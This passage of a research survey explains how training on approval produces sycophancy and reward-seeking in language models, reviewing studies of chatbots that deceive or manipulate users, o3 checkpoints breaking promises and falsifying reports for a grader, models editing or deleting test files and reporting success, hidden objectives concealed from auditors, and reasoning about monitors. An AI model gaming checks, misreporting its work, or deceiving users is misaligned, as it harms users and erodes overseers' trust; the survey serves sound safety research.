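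The researchers also gave a trained model a hidden scratchpad to reason in before answering. This model had been trained with 10% gameable users and without a scratchpad. They showed it the same user twice, once with each set of traits.

The model's reasoning almost never led it away from the harmful answer. The reasoning usually justified the answer as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and often endorsed manipulating or deceiving people for their own good. It rarely included openly harmful motives. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because training had rewarded the answers and the justifications shifted to fit them.

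There is only weak evidence that this is sense 3, a policy acting on beliefs about its evaluator. The model wrote only vague remarks unless it was very forcefully instructed to reflect on its reasons, so the instruction may have produced some of what the researchers found. They also note that written reasoning need not match the process that produces an answer. The model could have written much the same text if the profile triggered a habit and it then invented an excuse. The reasoning before a harmful answer can also sound caring, which is a practical problem for anyone who monitors scratchpads.

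### Two fixes that fell short

The first attempted fix was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, harmful behaviour in the therapy environment fell very little. But the models scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the fix had worked.

The second was a filter: GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the policy could train on them. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a low threshold, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

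The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political environments, it caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking environment, filtering could stop the policy from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let this through, although its instructions included an explanation that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception.

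In game terms, the filter changed the evaluator, and the policy moved to a new best response, an answer that satisfied the user and passed the filter. The user who hears about the weather is arguably worse off than the one who hears a false confirmation, because the second user finds out when no ticket arrives.

### How realistic the users were

Simulated users, not real people, gave all the feedback in these experiments. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool always to fail, or for users to try something harmful and then rate the chatbot higher. But they say they wanted to show that the model's behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Running the experiment on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy case, hard to justify ethically. Their main argument is that only a small minority of real users need to resemble the simulated ones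 for the behaviour to emerge. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study with human raters, though how far that result extends to ordinary training is disputed.

The minority argument is good, but it leaves out how strong the cue is. In the example with gains of 3 and losses of 5, the policy needs to be 62.5% sure that a user is gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is 1.7 times as common among them as among other users is enough. If 2% are, the cue must be about 82 times as common. The simulated profiles provided a cue of roughly that strength because Claude wrote the trait into them. Real people's messages may provide such a strong cue less often, though long conversations and stored memories make it more likely.

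The simulated feedback was also cleaner than real feedback, since every conversation got a rating. In three environments, the rater was the same model that the policy had started from, so some of what the policy learned may be specific to how that model rates conversations.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user appeared in about 1 in 300.

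In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. So some real users approve of answers that may harm them, as assumed in the simulation. However, the raters were self-selected, and Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings.

### Annotators and users

A paid annotator usually judges answers to a prompt that someone else wrote, so the policy has no information about that annotator and can exploit only errors that are common among annotators as a group. A user's prompt, history and stored memories describe the person who will rate the answer, so the policy can also exploit errors particular to that user. Williams and colleagues note that this distinction is less clear when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because they then also reveal something about who is judging.

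Their goals also differ. Annotators follow instructions about what counts as good, while users react to how an exchange went for them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of signal in one system at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which users do for about 1 message in 1,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this score and on helpfulness and safety scores based on expert annotators' judgements. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live traffic.

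| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in annotator-based helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The more the model trained on users' approval, the lower it scored on the annotators' standard. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was continuing the conversation.

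The goodbyes are an example of sense 1, a surface feature associated with approval. The rise in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, perhaps only because people in those conversations respond more to warmth. This difference doesn't show that the model singled out particular users, and Han and colleagues do not report a matched comparison of the same request from different kinds of user.

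Wen and colleagues' experiment used annotators the policy had not encountered before, so it cannot show targeting. The Meta test shows that real users' approval can move a deployed model away from what annotators call helpful. Only the simulations show that training on feedback can lead a model to treat users differently, and those users were artificial.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the everyday form of sense 2, is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. It needs no hidden profile, because the cue is the view the user has just stated or implied.

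Feedback from annotators, as well as from users, can teach a reward model to favor agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons. An agreeable answer may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when raters judge answers to their own prompts, as users do. The three researchers therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that feedback from such raters produces more sycophantic models.

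They also worked out when training amplifies the bias. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Under the training objective given earlier, the share after training, $p'$, satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

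Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$. The last factor is then $e^1$, about 2.7, and agreement rises to 40%.

Only the average scores matter when the drift penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can decide the outcome when it is weak. Suppose corrections still score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a very flattering one, scores 3. Agreement now has the lower average, 0.3. With $\beta = 5$, its share falls slightly, to 19.7%. With $\beta = 0.5$, its share rises to 79%, even though a developer who compared only the average scores would have predicted a fall.

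Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so the two effects partly cancel in an average over all prompts.

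A model can also learn to treat people differently before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before any fine-tuning to release. The researchers inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" into multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. Every base model deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between claims, the released model ranked them in the same order as its base model. A model that treats a professor and a layman differently may therefore have learned to do so from ordinary text, so the matched test needs a run from before preference training.

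The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects developed differently. When the user asked "Are you sure?" and said the answer seemed wrong, the base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. This increase began with training on written examples. Preference training then made the Tülu 3 models give up answers less often, while the OLMo 2 models did so more often after each stage.

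### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

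The tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training had taught the model to do something that users wrongly approve of, the trial would have counted it as an improvement.

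OpenAI's sycophantic update is the best-known case of user feedback contributing to a failure in a deployed product, but it cannot show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for a version of the update without this new signal. It also did not say whether some users got worse treatment than others. It had seen memory, where a chatbot keeps its cues about a particular person, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

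### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Sycophancy has not declined steadily since. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise in Gemini 2.5 was small on average and concentrated in particular categories and model variants.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran a version of the matched test on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already given an answer and asked for the answer again, once with an added line from the user and once without. The effect of that line is the difference in how often the answer changed. They used 240 short moral dilemmas to compare a user who was fairly confident of the opposite view with one who mildly disputed the answer without offering another.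 The table gives the effects in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A ranking by one column is almost no use for predicting a ranking by the other, since the average rank correlation between the two kinds of line was −0.01 across ten of the models. Claude Opus 5 did not move even on dilemmas where its own answers varied. Averages also hid large differences between dilemmas. On the ten dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 5's own answers were most evenly divided, the opposing view changed its answer 92 points more often, compared with 25.5 points overall.

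Changing an answer is also sometimes the right response. On arithmetic problems, which have one right answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view, and when its reply showed no working, it gave in 98% of the time. Measuring sycophancy only by how often answers change would treat Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's errors as the same behavior.

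Most of these models ran without extended reasoning, and the results may differ with it. Huang and Zhang also varied what the user said but not who the user was. The same replays could test for targeting if each ran twice, once with the profile of a trusting user and once with the profile of an independent one, with everything else unchanged.

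## Testing whether behaviour follows the model's beliefs about its grader

Williams and colleagues could not tell whether their chatbot held beliefs about gameable users or had only learned to react to certain words in a profile. The same problem arises with automated graders. If a grader runs a program's tests and the developers also want those tests to pass, a model that aims to satisfy the developers and one that aims to satisfy the grader will both write a working program. The two models behave differently only where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

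*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for sense 3 by changing a model's beliefs about its grader while keeping the prompt the same. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring script in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid retraining. It excludes the simulated robot that held its hand in front of the camera, because the robot had no representation of a grader.

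Models sometimes write about their graders unprompted, but they can also act on beliefs they never write down, so Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour.

### Changing a belief with invented documents

Their method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of invented articles, memos and forum threads that all treat some claim as true. The researchers write a description of a fictional world, and a language model extracts facts from it and expands them into about 4,600 documents. The documents describe what someone rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so that the model being tested cannot simply copy the behaviour.

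Most of the claims were about choices of Python style that have no correct answer. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension", put text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or let the program fail. The documents attributed preferences between these options to four parties: the grader that scores code in OpenAI's training, OpenAI's leadership, the people who use coding assistants, and an invented European Union law. The law served as a control, because a model has little reason to follow it when writing code.

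Højmark and colleagues first tried changing one belief at a time in models they had trained to please a known party. The test failed because the models' style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer.

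A simplified model shows why it ruins the measurement. Let the log-odds of writing a comprehension be

$$a + w_G\, b_G + w_D\, b_D$$

Here $b_G$ is $+1$ if the model believes the grader wants comprehensions and $-1$ if it believes the grader wants loops, and $b_D$ is defined the same way for the developer. The weights $w_G$ and $w_D$ measure the influence of each belief. Suppose the documents mention only the grader, and the model assumes that the developer agrees. Reversing the preference stated in the documents then moves the log-odds by $2(w_G + w_D)$. The log-odds move by 4 whether the model is influenced only by its belief about the grader ($w_G = 2$, $w_D = 0$) or only by its belief about the developer ($w_G = 0$, $w_D = 2$).

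If the documents give the two parties opposite preferences, reversing them moves the log-odds by $2(w_G - w_D)$. The first model now moves by $+4$ and the second by $-4$. This is the contrastive version of the test. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants style $f$ and the developer wants the alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, with prompts that mention neither preference. If style $f$ appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's outputs and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, the gap is the difference between their log-odds:

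$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the developer. Log-odds keep a shift near 0% or 100% from looking too small. A rise from 1% to 5% adds 1.65 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 50% to 84%.

The gap measures relative influence, so a model scores zero if it gives the grader and the developer equal weight or if it ignores both.

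### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training.

In one task, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish some code. It can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool, so it has to break the promise or leave the task undone. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

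| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise are $0.87/0.13 \approx 6.7$ in one copy and $0.09/0.91 \approx 0.1$ in the other. Their logarithms, 1.90 and −2.31, differ by about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, the logarithms are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of about 0.75. Reversing the beliefs therefore multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, compared with about 2.1 early on.

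The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before training on any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty made the model mostly keep its promise. One explanation is that the checkpoint already assumed completion was rewarded.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents discuss honesty so much. Comparing the two copies removes any such effect they share, but the drop shows that the documents changed more than the intended belief.

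In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers say they picked this transcript for illustration. In a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the gap was again small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

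These honesty experiments only compared the grader with leadership. The gap could also have grown because leadership's wishes came to matter less, or because the late checkpoint was better at applying anything it had learned from documents. The coding-style experiments help check these explanations because they include pairs of parties without the grader.

### Coding style over the training run

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these posed an ethical dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the model's code.

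Averaged over the evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three other parties, while the gaps between those other parties changed much less. If the invented EU law had almost no influence to begin with, its influence could not have fallen much, so the gap between it and the grader must have grown mostly because the grader's influence increased.

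For all three comparisons, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew. That estimate accounts for chance in the sampled outputs but not in the training. Each setting had only one fine-tuned copy per direction, and all the checkpoints came from one reinforcement learning run of one model family. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. This is reassuring, although the five repeats used heavily overlapping sets of documents and an earlier training recipe.

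The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems and on the promise task, but the probability that it grew on coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas was only 17%.

Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations. All four checkpoints could name the grader's preferred style when asked directly, so the late checkpoint had not just learned the documents better. The trend also appeared among outputs with similar amounts of reasoning, and when the researchers measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds.

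The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often while reasoning. The growth persisted when the researchers kept only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of the ten ethical-conflict evaluations, so this result provides only weak support.

A harder problem is that when the checkpoints mentioned anyone's preferences, they almost always mentioned the grader's. The contrastive test forces a choice only if the model recalls both preferences. A model that recalls that graders like single quotes, but not that leadership likes double quotes, might still be trying to please leadership. It could assume that leadership shares the graders' preference, which would be belief transfer again.

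Selective memory may itself result from reward-seeking. The models trained to please one party recalled that party's preferences best. In the most extreme case, a leadership-pleasing model correctly reported what EU law preferred only 27% of the time, but after training on the EU documents alone it did so every time. Even so, the coding-style results don't show whether a model is overriding its developers or not thinking of them. The promise-breaking transcript is clearer, because the model recalled both preferences and followed the grader's.

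### Models whose target is known

To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the model tasks in which these parties wanted different things and instructed it to side with one of them. They kept the runs where it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction, and trained the model on the result.

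On short Python problems, the test identified the right party for all three versions. When the style was comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour over users. On the other three evaluations, however, the user-pleasing version also had a small gap in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues blame that version of the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training shifted the gap towards users on all four evaluations. If they are right, a change in the gap is more trustworthy than its sign. A gap of zero in a new model is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results.

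Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the grader and the other three parties for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat on tests |
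|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly, which fits these figures. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why a model changes how it builds lists. The training seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker. On the promise task, its gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error.

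The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they can't show how the released o3 behaves. But gpt-oss-120b is a finished model that anyone can download, and it favoured the grader by 33 points before Redwood trained it to cheat. Reward-seeking on this measure is therefore not confined to unfinished models, though these experiments don't show how much of it safety training removed from o3.

### Putting the reward in the prompt

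Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. A user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like stray metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

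The model followed a hint about reward over a direct request, but it might have treated the metadata as another instruction or the whole prompt as a puzzle. A researcher could test this by keeping the wording but attributing the preference for even numbers to someone not involved in the grading. If the model still chose even numbers just as often, the hint about reward would not explain the choice.

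Højmark and colleagues ran five tests, including the odd-and-even one. They used prompts or files to set a grader's wishes against other instructions or to ask the model whom it serves. The early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking on two tests, the late one on two others, and they tied on the fifth.

They also wrote the contrastive preferences directly into coding prompts. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's lead over users grew from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, but its lead over leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer message, the gaps were larger in the early checkpoint. The results were even less stable for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model with safety training. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden task turned the grader's leads of 19 and 40 points into deficits of 9 and 5.

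Højmark and colleagues conclude that a stated conflict can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints, because capable models recognise the test and reason about what the tester wants. GPT-5.5's reversal supports this. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink its gaps in any test that relies on the prompt.

Part of the researchers' case for trusting the documents, though, is that the prompt-based results contradict the increase they expected and found with documents. Anyone who doubts that increase could say this shows only that the two methods disagree. The better reason to trust the documents is that the researchers used them to detect the change in Redwood's models, which they had not trained.

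### A model taught what reward models get wrong

Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency that had developed during training for other purposes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately created one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether auditors could find it. Their experiment also shows that a model that learns to exploit some errors can go on to exploit others.

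They first trained the model on about 520,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. These reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and to Python code with unconventional variable names, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The fictional study stressed that these preferences did not reflect what users wanted, which makes belief transfer less likely.

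Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with written examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They never rewarded it for exploiting the other five, and they removed any written example in which one of those five could have applied. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with extra verses about the task itself.

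The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance. The original model's rates are above zero because, for instance, some of its recipes contain chocolate anyway.

| Stage | 47 rewarded errors | 5 unrewarded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the written examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

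Knowing about the reward models' errors barely changed the model's behaviour. Training it to exploit 47 of them more than doubled its exploitation of the other five. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this increase, and the same training without the documents about the errors had a much smaller effect. The spread to the other five therefore depended on what the model had learned about reward models.

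The model also exploited errors it first learned about in the prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model preference, such as a preference for needless blocks of code. They then asked about a different article. As training went on, the model became more likely to adopt the preference when the article reporting it attributed it to reward models than when it named another group, such as mathematicians.

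This experiment is closer to RLHF than the one with a code grader because it concerns reward models. But the researchers set out to produce the behaviour. Their written examples came from a model told to maximise its reward-model score, and they removed that instruction before training on the answers. Ordinary RLHF has no such step. The experiment also had only five unrewarded errors, though choosing the five in two other ways gave similar results. It shows that a model can learn to exploit whatever it believes reward models score highly, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

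Asking the model would probably not have revealed the problem. After Marks and colleagues trained it to conceal its objective, the share of probing questions that led it to discuss the errors fell from 39% to 3%. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

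### Human raters as the believed evaluator

Neither study changed what a model believes about the people who rate it. A study of beliefs about human raters could use the same kind of documents, but these should describe what raters check, because misleading answers take advantage of what raters don't check.

Researchers could teach one copy of the policy that raters compare every quotation with its source but never redo a calculation, and teach another copy that raters redo every calculation but never open the source. They would also teach both copies that the developers want quotations and calculations to be correct. Before the test, they should question each copy directly to confirm that it remembers what the raters check and what the developers want. They would then give both copies the same long reports to summarise, and count the invented quotations and wrong figures in the summaries.

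A policy that acts on these beliefs should make more errors of whichever kind it thinks nobody checks. Suppose it invents quotations in 30% of summaries when it believes they go unchecked and in 10% when it believes raters check them, and that the same rates hold for errors in calculations. The log-odds of each kind of error are then 1.35 higher when the policy believes that kind goes unchecked, and the two gaps add up to 2.7. If the documents had instead made one copy careless about everything, that copy would make both kinds of error at a rate of 30%, and the other copy would make both at 10%. The two gaps would then be $+1.35$ and $-1.35$, which add up to zero.

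The study also needs a control like the invented EU law. Another pair of copies could learn from documents that describe the same checking habits in people who rate an unrelated product. If these copies' errors also followed those habits, the documents would be affecting their behaviour in some way other than through their beliefs about their own raters.

Paid annotators are easier to study than users. An annotator and the person the model is supposed to help are usually different people, so the documents can describe them as wanting different things. A user who presses thumbs-up fills both roles, so the documents would have to distinguish what users approve of at the time from what they would endorse after learning the facts, and a model may conflate the two.

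To test whether human ratings cause reward-seeking, the researchers would need several training runs, checkpoints from before and after training on those ratings, and a comparison policy trained on gold labels. They would also need a policy that can form detailed beliefs about its raters, and the 7-billion-parameter models in Wen and colleagues' experiment may not have been able to.

The last step would use real raters, because counting errors can show that a policy takes advantage when it believes a check is missing, but not that its answers fool anyone. One group of raters would check only quotations and another only calculations, and the researchers would compare how many wrong answers each group accepted from each copy.

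## Looking for the grader in the model's reasoning and activations

Højmark and colleagues changed what their models believed about graders and measured how the models' behaviour shifted. Researchers can also look for the grader more directly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with access to that text can search it for mentions of graders, tests and monitors. Developers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for every token it reads or writes.

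Written reasoning can show that a model considered a grader and what it concluded, but not that this affected its behaviour. A model might write that hidden tests could catch a shortcut, then avoid the shortcut for some other reason. To find out, researchers have to alter the reasoning, or whatever produces it, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can conclude even less from reasoning that never mentions a grader, because a model can act on something it doesn't write down. Innocent-sounding reasoning doesn't prove much either, as Williams and colleagues found when their chatbot justified harmful answers as good for the user.

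### Metagaming during o3's training

Players of a tabletop game metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses the word for a model that reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the task as presented. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it can be wrong about what earns reward. In one transcript, a version of o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone might inspect the record, and decided to obey.

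Obeying was the right choice, so metagaming isn't misbehaviour in itself. But if a model obeys because someone may be looking, its good behaviour under inspection is weak evidence of what it would do when it believed nobody was looking.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya used an automated monitor to check each sample of the model's reasoning for metagaming. They compared checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, on two sets of tests. The first set gave the model reasons to lie, falsify records or underperform on purpose, and the second consisted of hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. Metagaming became more common on both as training progressed. Explicit recognition of an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the first set, although this training included no such tests, and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

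In the test about falsifying a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed roughly constant. A model that reasons at greater length will mention graders more often because it mentions more of everything, but that can't explain the increase in this test.

Incentives also affected how often the model reasoned about being evaluated. In a question-answering test, the prompt told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned about being evaluated much more often as training went on. The researchers saw no such increase when they reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. Mentioning an evaluation was therefore not enough to cause the increase. The model may have had less to think about in the reversed version, where it had no reason to hold back.

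As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work. Across five of the alignment tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The name apparently came from Redwood Research, and the model used it for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to spot terms like "watchers", which a search for "grader" would have missed.

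What counts as outside the task depends on what the task's author had in mind. Someone who asks for working code usually expects it to be tested, so thinking about tests is part of the job. One published transcript involves a question about whether a text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", which nobody could answer without thinking about oversight. Other cases are clearer, such as a model that searches its files for a grader nobody mentioned. Because some cases are ambiguous, the counts are better evidence of a change over training, on the same tests with the same monitor, than of how common metagaming is in absolute terms.

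The released o3 differed from the last capabilities checkpoint in ways that depended on the test.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

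The result in the last row may well be a success, but the model could instead have learned to think about oversight without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which had happened.

Written metagaming is rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT traffic. These figures can't be compared because they use different units and come from different models. Both include only cases that were flagged and confirmed by hand. In the confirmed cases, the models never showed awareness that they were in deployment.

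### Decoding activations into text

Anthropic has looked for cases where a model is aware of a grader but doesn't mention it in its text. Its main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which learns to compress the activations at one token into a short English description from which it can rebuild them. Researchers read these descriptions, but Anthropic warns that they sometimes contain invented details. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it reasons about the idea or acts on it.

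Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026) describes two such cases. In one, the prompt told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about grading, but the decoder produced phrases such as "grading will check this", and about 10% of the tokens decoded as reasoning about a grader. The prompt stated that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so the model had good reason to expect a grader. Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether it affected the model's behavior.

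Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported a systematic study. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. The study used a different version of that model, and Anthropic warns that the differences could change the results significantly.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's output in each coding episode, decoded them, and checked the descriptions for grader awareness. Claude then reviewed the descriptions alongside a summary of the task and the nearby text, and decided whether the awareness was missing from the text and whether it was nominal or exploitative. Nominal awareness means noting that a grader exists, while exploitative awareness means considering how the grader will interpret the model's actions. This definition of "exploitative" is broad enough to include a student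 who wonders how an examiner will read an answer.

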